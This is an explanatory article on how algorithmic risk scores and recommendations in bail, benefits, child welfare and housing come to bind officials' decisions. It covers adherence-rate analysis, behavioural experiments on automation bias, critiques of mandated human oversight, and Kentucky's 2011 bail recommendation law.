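# How algorithmic scores and rankings become binding decisions in public administration

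## What scores, cut-offs and recommendations are, and where discretion enters

Governments use scores and rankings to advise officials on individual cases. A score is a number or category that a system assigns to a person or case, usually an estimate of risk or need. Judges see scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, tax offices use them to choose which returns to check, and homelessness services use them to rank households when there are fewer places than applicants. The legal power to decide usually stays with the frontline official, meaning the caseworker, police officer, judge or assessor who deals with the case.

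Even so, a system's advice can come to settle cases through habit, incentives, software or law. This process, called hardening, raises the question of when the advice becomes the decision. When the same advice settles thousands of cases in the same way, it also works as a general policy, even if no one adopted it as one.

### From data to decision

Several people make choices before a score reaches the official. One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple, public statistical formula that American courts use at bail hearings. Its designers chose to use nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and to leave out race and gender. They also defined risk as missing a court date, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the PSA in Dane County,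 Wisconsin, where the judge sees the first two risks on six-level scales and the third as a yes-or-no flag.

A score of 4 leads to a particular action only once somebody sets a cut-off, the value at which the suggested or required action changes. For the PSA, this happens locally. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a handbook from an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, sets out a procedure in which judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others meet to fill in a grid. Each box matches a pair of scores with a presumed level of release, from no conditions to close monitoring. At first the group does not know how often people with a given score fail in its own county, so it may have to use figures from the places where the developers built the tool. There, people with the lowest score on both scales had a success rate of about 90%.

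According to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review July 2017 to March 2022*, each jurisdiction sets its own grid and also decides which cases to score and which charges count as violent. Bernalillo County counts all arson as violent. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* sorts defendants into five risk levels, and a violence flag moves a defendant up one level.

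A recommendation is an explicit suggestion of what to do, based on the score but separate from it. In Dane County, a second formula combines the three scores with the county's resources and tolerance for risk to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature without a deposit. APPR leaves cash bail out of its model grids, on the ground that adequate studies do not show that it improves court attendance or public safety. Two counties could therefore give a defendant the same scores but make different recommendations.

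The official then decides. APPR's *Promoting Success* describes the grid's release levels as guidelines and leaves the final decision to the judge, who may depart from the recommendation, or "override" it. Discretion is the legal and practical freedom to choose between permissible decisions. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, trace the idea to a 1969 definition that covers "possible courses of action and inaction", so declining to investigate is a decision too. A judge using the PSA can weigh the charges, what the lawyers and victims report, and the defendant's job and housing. But the local team also affects how much discretion the judge has in practice. APPR advises the team to limit the types of situation that justify an exception, because too many would overwhelm the rule.

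The last stage is review by a supervisor, an appeals office or a court. The rules of review are also a policy choice, because they determine whether a person can challenge the data and the cut-off or only the final decision. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US government advisory body, warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

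### Kinds of tool

Karanicolas also points out that the term "algorithmic tools" could include a pocket calculator. Separating four kinds of tool makes it easier to find out who made the policy.

A rule-based tool applies if-then statements that people wrote. For Dutch speeding fines, a camera records the speed and a computer looks up the fixed fine, without predicting anything. Some scores are also rule-based. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used to rank homeless people by vulnerability, adds up points under a rubric that its designers set in advance.

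A regression score adds up weighted facts, using weights that analysts estimate from the outcomes of past cases. The formula stays fixed until someone revises it, and it may fit on a single page. Machine-learning software finds patterns in training data with less guidance and can combine many variables in ways that nobody wrote down. This makes a person's score harder to explain, but the agency still chooses which outcome to predict and where to set the cut-off.

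An agency can ask a language model, which generates text in reply to written instructions, to rank applicants without specifying any weights or cut-off, so much of the policy lies in the wording of the instructions. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. The researchers asked models which of two households should have priority for longer-term housing, and built a full ranking from the answers for many pairs. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models, and did not match the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less well than the official scores, which were themselves poor predictors. To keep the records confidential, the researchers used models that they could run on their own machines in 2025, so the results do not measure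 what later and stronger models can do. Unlike the models tested, a fixed formula gives the same score for the same data every time, so an applicant can check the result against a published cut-off.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a benefits agency scores 10,000 claims from 1 to 10 for the risk of overpayment and investigates every claim at or above a cut-off. In this invented example, 150 claims score 10, and 40% of them are actually overpaid. Another 250 score 9 (30% overpaid), 400 score 8 (20%) and 700 score 7 (12%). The other 8,500 score lower. Assume also that investigators always determine correctly whether a claim was overpaid.

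| Cut-off | Claims investigated | Overpaid claims found | Correctly paid claims investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 400 | 135 | 265 |
| 8 | 800 | 215 | 585 |
| 7 | 1,500 | 299 | 1,201 |

If the agency lowers the cut-off from 8 to 7, it investigates 700 more people. It finds 84 more overpayments and investigates 616 more people needlessly. The predictions do not change. A more accurate model would change the figures in the table, but somebody would still have to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable for each overpayment found.

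Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that most comparisons of bail algorithms with judges leave open the level of risk at which detention is right, because liberty and safety seem to have no common measure. He describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Other survey methods might give different answers. Still, a county that detains people above some score has decided what level of risk justifies detention, even if nobody there discussed it.

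A budget often sets the cut-off. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines what happens when an agency serves people strictly in order of rank until the money runs out. If there are *B* places, *A* people in the higher-ranked groups and *n* people in the group where the places run out, each person in that group has a chance of (*B* − *A*)/*n*, assuming they all have an equal chance. Suppose the example above involved 1,000 places in a support programme instead of investigations. The 800 people who score 8 or more all get in, and the 700 who score 7 compete for the remaining 200 places, a chance of about 29%. If another 100 people apply and score 8 or more, that chance falls to 14%, even though nothing about the 700 people has changed.

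Strict ranking is a choice. An agency could instead reserve a share of the places for each group, which Moon and Guha call weighted prioritization, so that no group is shut out entirely. The agency also chooses how much of its budget to spend on places. Narayanan notes that data and models cost money too, and cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that under certain conditions an agency does more good by spending that money on extra places than on better predictions.

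### From caseworkers to system designers

Officials were making policy through individual decisions long before agencies used scores. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Rules rarely fit every situation, so the officials who apply them have to interpret them. Heavy caseloads also keep officials from treating each person individually, so they develop routines for handling people in bulk. Lipsky wrote that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". The alternative to a score is therefore a mix of individual judgment and existing routines, some of them bad.

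Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in large agencies this policy-making power had moved. Their main example is Dutch student grants, a rule-based system that makes no predictions. Grant officers once knew many of their applicants and set the amounts by judgment. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

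The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and fixed categories gradually replaced personal estimates. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 statute then specified the assessment in detail. Form processors replaced the grant officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

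Bovens and Zouridis call this sort of agency a screen-level bureaucracy, and one that handles whole cases without staff a system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the designers decide what a vague term in the statute means and which databases to connect. For example, one interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses was built into the grant software, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation.

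The shift has since gone further. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They add that data analysts have also gained discretion, because analysts decide what marks a case as risky. They limit their claim to large agencies that process routine cases and do not extend it to police, courts or schools. Even in the large agencies, frontline officials keep some discretion that is hard to see. An official who cannot change the output can sometimes change the input, and one Dutch study found that computerised records concealed officials' room for interpretation without removing it. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI spreads discretion differently across the levels of an organisation, which fits this evidence better than the view that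 discretion is simply lost.

One argument for limiting frontline discretion is that, as the examples of the car and the sewing show, students in the same position got different grants because of what an official happened to see or assume. Fixed rules treat like cases alike and give auditors and courts a standard to check against. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (software that encodes legal rules) fully supported them. The same research found most errors where the software gave incomplete support, as advisory tools do by design, and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

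The argument for keeping discretion is that it lets officials respond to facts that no rule foresaw. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system, the law no longer allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis regard such rigidity as a form of arbitrariness, because the agency ignores relevant circumstances. Narayanan notes that judges often override risk scores on moral grounds that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study he cites, however, only 10% of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they departed from it.

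These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most cases are routine. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses for unusual cases, public access to the decision trees, and parliamentary scrutiny of the software. The scrutiny is the most urgent of these, because a bad definition in the software affects every applicant, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people on one caseload.

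### What an adherence rate can show

Where officials formally keep their discretion, agencies often look at the adherence rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. APPR cites a study in which judges usually decided in line with the grid, and presents this as a benefit. But a high rate may mean either that officials are deferring to the tool or that they reached the same view on their own.

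Let *p* be the share of cases in which officials would have agreed with the tool without seeing its recommendation. In the remaining cases, let *d* be the share in which they defer to it. The adherence rate *a* is then

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The formula assumes that officials who already agree with the recommendation never switch away once they see it. An office that defers heavily can have the same adherence rate as one that never defers. For example, if the adherence rate is 0.95 and *p* is 0.8, officials disagreed at first in a fifth of cases and gave way in three quarters of those, so *d* = 0.75. If the adherence rate is the same but *p* is 0.95, then *d* = 0 and the recommendation changed no decisions.

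*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance in the same way as *d*, as the probability that a person follows the tool when their own judgment differed from it. Reliance cannot be measured where the person and the tool agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. To find *p*, researchers need decisions that officials made without the recommendation.

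The Dane County trial supplies the figures for the formula, because Ben-Michael and colleagues showed the judge the PSA material in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the material and in 75.5% with it, which gives a *d* of about 0.19. If the judge also switched away from the recommendation in some cases of initial agreement, the true figure is higher. It would be about 0.30 if this happened in one in twenty of those cases. The data are interim and concern a single judge, but they are in line with Dyevre's review (2026) in *Man and Machine*, which finds at most modest effects of such aids on bail and sentencing so far. The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was shown. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the judge rejected 30% of the recommendations, which is the rate of disagreement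 in cases where the judge had not seen one.

Because *d* is an average, it can hide selective adherence, in which officials follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. *p* can also drift. Officials who have worked with a tool for years may come to judge cases as the tool does, and their deference will then look like independent agreement. A baseline from before the agency adopted the tool guards against this, but few agencies can reconstruct one afterwards.

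A recommendation can harden by four routes, and several may operate at once:

- Habit: officials stop forming a view of their own first, a pattern close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- Incentives: an override costs time, a written justification or blame if things go wrong, while agreement costs nothing.
- Software design: the program fills in the recommended decision by default, or offers no way to enter a different one.
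- Legal rule: a statute or regulation makes the score or the cut-off binding.

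## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Experimenters can separate deference from independent agreement by controlling who sees which advice. Their results are mainly relevant to how scores become binding through habit, because participants in online studies have no caseload, supervisor or agency software. Most participants in the studies below were members of the public or students, and the tools were statistical or machine-learning models, some invented for the experiments.

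### Scores from algorithms and scores from people

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people give more weight to a score when they believe an algorithm produced it. The researchers asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so members of the public do make such decisions. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

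The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dropped that teacher was following the score against other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected participants to do this more often when the score came from an algorithm, and would have counted that difference as automation bias.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
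|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among members of the public, the source of the score made no significant difference. The two samples together were large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. About four in five participants dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

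The civil servants followed the algorithm's advice significantly less than the consultants' advice. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud and used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant, which fits the researchers' view that the scandal caused the distrust.

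No group in these experiments decided without a score, so the results cannot be used to estimate *d*, the share of initial disagreements in which people defer to the score. They do suggest that, at least in this task, calling the source an "algorithm" does not make people much more likely to follow a score. A score from either source may still have changed some decisions.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

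In the second and third studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher to test for selective adherence. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The researchers limited this comparison to participants of Dutch descent.

Members of the public dropped the lowest-scoring teacher in 12.3% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and in 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). Most of the difference came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score, where the rates were 12.9% for the Moroccan name and 6.2% for a Dutch one. Among those who believed that an algorithm had produced it, the rates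 were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence affects both kinds of advice, because the contrast between the consultant and algorithm groups could be due to chance. However, the one-point gap in the algorithm group is weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dropping the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0% against 8.3%). The researchers again think the scandal is the most likely explanation, since it had made officials alert to ethnic profiling. They also acknowledge that civil servants on a government-linked survey panel may have given answers that made them look fair.

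Bail research gives the idea more support. In earlier experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review, lay participants followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. Records from Kentucky's courts suggest that judges there did something similar.

### How a score changes the weight given to risk

A risk score can change a person's decisions by drawing attention to risk, even if the person rejects every stereotype and predicts more accurately with the score. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate the prediction from the weight people give it. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online work platform. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial. The rest considered applications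 for government home-improvement loans, which are partly meant to help people whom banks turn away.

Within each setting, some participants saw a machine-learning model's estimate of risk, as a percentage, and others did not. The model made no recommendation. Separately, a quarter of participants predicted the risk in each case while the others made the decisions. Green and Chen kept these tasks apart because asking someone to estimate risk would itself make risk more prominent. They then used the average prediction for a case as the "perceived risk" behind the decisions about it, and fitted this equation (given here without its terms for individual participants and cases):

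log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *βr* + *S*(*γ* + *δr*)

Here *P* is the probability of detention or refusal, *r* is perceived risk in steps of ten percentage points, and *S* is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If a score only improves predictions, *γ* and *δ* are zero, because people who perceive the same risk make the same decision whether or not they see the score.

In the bail task, *γ* was −1.14 and *δ* was 0.27, so seeing the score made decisions depend more steeply on perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. In the loan task, *γ* was 0.74 and *δ* was close to zero, so seeing the score made participants more cautious at every level of risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, it raised an applicant's chance of refusal from 8.7% to 18.8%.

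Predictions improved in both settings. For loans, average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the refusal rate hardly changed. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only the predictions. With the added caution, the refusal rate was 23.2%. For bail, the new weighting reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

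Green and Chen call this a shift in policy because the policy is, in substance, a balance between risk and other aims. Bail decisions weigh the risk of a missed court date or a new crime against the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail does. If a new tool leads judges in general to give risk more weight, the working policy has changed without a vote or a debate. The judges might not notice the change. Participants who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

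One weakness is that the perceived risk came from a separate group of people, who earned a bonus for accurate predictions, while the people making decisions had no such bonus. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score than the predictors did, their own estimates of default would have stayed higher and refusals would have changed little, which is close to what happened with loans. The bail result is harder to explain this way, because perceived risk there fell by less than two points on average. Green and Chen also cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one, but it was impossible to tell from the design whether their predictions or their priorities had changed.

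### Whether people catch the worst errors

Agencies often justify keeping an official in the process by saying that the official will correct the tool when it is wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this claim with 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich. Each predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts such as family background and favourite subject. Participants chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had matched the accuracy of the two sources to within two percentiles and told participants that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They randomly selected 108 participants who had to accept the recommendation, while the other 184 could change it.

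Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, even though the recommended figure was already filled in. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They changed 60% of the worst recommendations, those off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they also moved the worst recommendations less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

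These gaps are small, and the task gave participants little chance to do better. They had no information that the model lacked, and nothing in a student's profile would have shown that the student did unexpectedly well in the test. They also never learned how accurate their earlier answers had been. A caseworker who has spoken to a family, by contrast, may know something that the model does not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners followed child-welfare scores less often when the scores were wrong.

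Mistaken advice can also do harm. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect help affected their judgments. One remedy is to have people commit to a view before they see the advice. Green and Chen cite earlier work in which this modestly improved accuracy and fairness, while feedback and explanations did not help.

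### What an online task leaves out

Vignettes and online tasks help researchers isolate a cause, because they can show the same case to hundreds of people, change one detail and attribute any difference in the answers to that detail. Researchers can also run these experiments before an agency adopts the tool. Green and Chen propose that agencies start with lay participants, move on to experts in the laboratory and then study the tool in use. To justify starting with lay participants, they cite research in which judges and financial professionals were as susceptible to framing effects as other people.

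Differences between groups may carry over to officials, but the rates at which people follow a score do not. About one in ten members of the public followed the score in the Dutch school-board task, while the Dane County judge's decisions matched the bail recommendation about three quarters of the time. The judge was not necessarily more deferential, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made the score conflict with the written evidence in every case, whereas the judge's decisions matched most recommendations even when the judge had not seen them.

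Overriding a tool at work can take time and paperwork and expose the person to blame, while rejecting advice in an online task does not. These consequences mostly discourage overrides, so an experiment without them may understate how often people follow the tool at work. Professional identity can have the opposite effect. Green and Chen cite ethnographic research in which judges resisted risk tools because they disliked the idea of software replacing or monitoring them. Online tasks do reproduce the haste of the job, since many bail decisions take only a few minutes.

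Participants cannot form a habit by making thirty decisions in a session of about twenty minutes. Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people have used reliable automation for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials could similarly become more deferential as they gain experience with accurate tools. Only studies of officials at work over months or years can test this.

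### Experts at work

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied child-protection teams in a large county in the western United States. Each team consists of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers and decides which reports of abuse or neglect to take further. A machine-learning model scores each report from 1 to 20 using the family's history in official records, but not the new allegation. Because of a technical fault in the case-management system, the score could appear in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

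Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to take up fewer low-risk reports and to assign more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive track. It did not change decisions on higher-risk reports. The effects were modest and faded after the first months. This decline is the opposite of growing deference, but the study measures the effect of making the score available, whether or not teams paid attention to it. Assignment to the morning and afternoon groups was also not truly random.

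*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in the 2022 admissions round of a selective American university. Two equally good models can disagree about the same person, and the experiment tested whether this uncertainty affected admissions decisions. The researchers trained two machine-learning models to predict admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. They did not know which model it came from and were not told how uncertain it was.

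Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement. The results rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would have improved an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

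Lee and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot distinguish between. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it while ignoring modest differences. The university also left room for judgment by presenting the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, with no recommendation or cut-off. The result is therefore weak evidence about agencies that turn a score into a default decision.

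### The case against relying on human oversight

Many laws address worries about algorithms by requiring that a person make the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills, and argues that this requirement can make things worse. Some of the policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a token human step. Others rely on officials to override bad advice, although most of the research reviewed finds that people override in the wrong cases. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They depend on officials understanding the tool, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more. This effect may matter more for language models, which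 can supply a written reason for any recommendation, than for tools that show only a number.

Green argues that requiring oversight that does not work gives a flawed tool legitimacy, because legislators and the public come to believe that someone is catching the errors. When harm occurs, the blame falls on the frontline official rather than the managers who chose the system. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

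Sele and Chugunova's results suggest that being able to adjust an algorithm's recommendation can falsely reassure people. When participants could adjust it, the share who chose the algorithm over a person rose from 66% to 73%. They also felt more confident in their predictions, although these were slightly less accurate.

Green's argument depends on the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, and field evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, where about two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. Haim and Vaithianathan describe another, by Grimon and Mills (2025), in which giving child-protection workers a predictive tool reduced hospital-reported injuries and narrowed racial gaps in intervention. Grimon and Mills compared workers with and without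 the tool, which matches the choice an agency usually faces. Much of the research behind Green's claim instead tests whether people improve on the algorithm's predictions when they depart from them. An override can make a prediction less accurate and still be justified, as when a judge is lenient with a young defendant on moral grounds.

This evidence suggests that oversight can work when officials have information that the tool lacks and the time and authority to act on it. Requiring oversight by law does not create those conditions, and Lee and colleagues caution that the admissions officers may not have been checking the scores at all. Green proposes that before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. A trial like Grimon and Mills's would provide such evidence, but officials'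 right to override the algorithm would not be enough.

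## Bail judges in Kentucky: the effect of a recommendation apart from the prediction

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together. The Dane County judge received both in the same material, so the trial there measures their joint effect. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a risk level for each defendant before June 2011, when the state legislature added a recommendation for most defendants without changing the scoring method. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright (2025) uses this sequence to estimate the effect of a recommendation on its own.

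### Bail by telephone

After an arrest in Kentucky, an officer of the state's pretrial agency interviews the defendant in jail, works out a risk score and telephones a judge within 24 hours of booking. The defendant is not on the call. The judge hears about the charges and the alleged incident, and decides in a few minutes whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a man in Fayette County who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Albright calls any decision that requires no money "lenient bail".

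At the time, officers used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a simple regression score in the form of a checklist. The agency had fitted it to state records to predict whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. Officers added up points for twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case counted for 7 points, while an earlier failure to appear, a past misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a verified local address counted for 2 each. A defendant with all four scored 13, and one who also had a past felony conviction scored 14. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as "low" risk, 6 to 13 as "moderate" and 14 to 24 as "high". Officers told the judge only the level.

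The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Legislators were asking for a large change. About 90% of cases scored below 14, yet judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32%. According to Albright, a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

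### Separating the advice from the score

The recommendation in the 2011 law gave judges no new information about risk, because it followed automatically from the risk level they had already heard. If lenient bail became more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones, the recommendation must have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk. This conclusion holds only if judges were already using the levels and nothing else in the law affected the two groups differently.

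Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. In the first comparison, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%. The increase appears at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points at a score of 0, where judges had already set lenient bail in 60% of cases, and 10.1 points at a score of 13, where they had done so in 18%.

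With *p* at 0.31 and *a* at 0.46, the formula for the adherence rate gives a *d* of about 0.22, close to the 0.19 for the Dane County judge. Kentucky's judges still required money bail or refused release in more than half of the cases with a lenient recommendation.

The second comparison looks at cases close to the cut-off. Albright measures the gap in lenient bail between scores of 13 and 14 before and after the law, and subtracts the earlier gap from the later one. The later gap alone would mislead, because it also reflects two differences besides the recommendation. The judge hears "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and the share of defendants with a past felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap is meant to remove their effect.

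| Boundary | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | Level, and after the law also the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | Level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges set lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 points amounts to an increase of about 40%.

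The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges had never heard the levels before, part of the 6.2 points reflects a prediction that was new to them, not the recommendation. Albright uses the lower boundary to estimate how large that part could be, because cases on both sides of it carry the same recommendation. The gap there before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards (7.9 against 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases.

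The effect of the recommendation, in percentage points, is then 6.2 − 0.2*L*, where *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". *L* is unknown, but 0.8*L* cannot exceed the earlier gap of 6.5 points, so *L* is between 0 and 8.1. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions. The 2025 version of the study reports this range, while a March 2024 draft reported an effect of 50%.

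The range depends heavily on the 80% figure, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same formula would put the lower bound at about zero. A further test avoids this problem by using only misdemeanour cases with a score of 0. These defendants have no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so a judge hardly needs a label to see that the risk is low. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. Hearing an official say "low risk" might still reassure a judge, but better prediction seems unlikely to explain so large a change.

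House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences from the analysis to avoid mistaking a change in which defendants came before the judges for a change in how the judges decided.

### Cover for a visible mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Kentucky elects its judges, so they may lose their jobs over visible mistakes. Albright told McKay that once the legislature had recommended release, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

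In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs. Money bail costs the judge something only if the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. Lenient bail costs the judge something only if the defendant misbehaves. Let *m* be the risk of misconduct and *C* its cost to the judge after a lenient decision. Let *q* be the chance that money bail leads to detention and *J* the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge requires money when

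*mC* > *qJ*

For example (the numbers are invented), suppose half of defendants cannot pay and *J* is 4, so money bail has an expected cost of 2. Suppose also that *C* is 10 without a recommendation and 8 with one, because the legislature takes a fifth of the blame.

| Risk of misconduct | Cost of lenient bail without the recommendation | Cost with it | Decision without it | Decision with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
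| 15% | 1.5 | 1.2 | Lenient | Lenient |
| 22% | 2.2 | 1.76 | Money bail | Lenient |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.4 | Money bail | Money bail |

The judge has learned nothing new about the defendant with a 22% risk, but has raised the cut-off from 20% to 25% because a mistake now brings the judge less blame. The defendant with a 30% risk still has to pay, which is an override under the new law. Partial protection from blame therefore changes some decisions and leaves many others unchanged.

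In the model in McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a mistake is worse for an official if it also went against the recommendation. They suggest this may be because an override can trigger an audit or a public backlash, or because people may feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from a default.

Let *j* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved and *k* the harm of releasing someone who misbehaves. Without advice, the judge should release anyone whose risk is at most *j*/(*j* + *k*). If the tool recommends jail, an added penalty *x* for a mistaken override lowers this limit to *j*/(*j* + *k* + *x*). With *j* = 1, *k* = 4 and *x* = 5, the limit falls from 20% to 10%. Suppose a judge considers the recommendation, learns in court that the defendant has just moved in with family, and puts the risk at 15%. The judge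 would release this defendant if there were no penalty, but the penalty makes jail the safer choice. The judge's own information then has no effect on the outcome, which McLaughlin and Spiess count as a loss for everyone except the judge.

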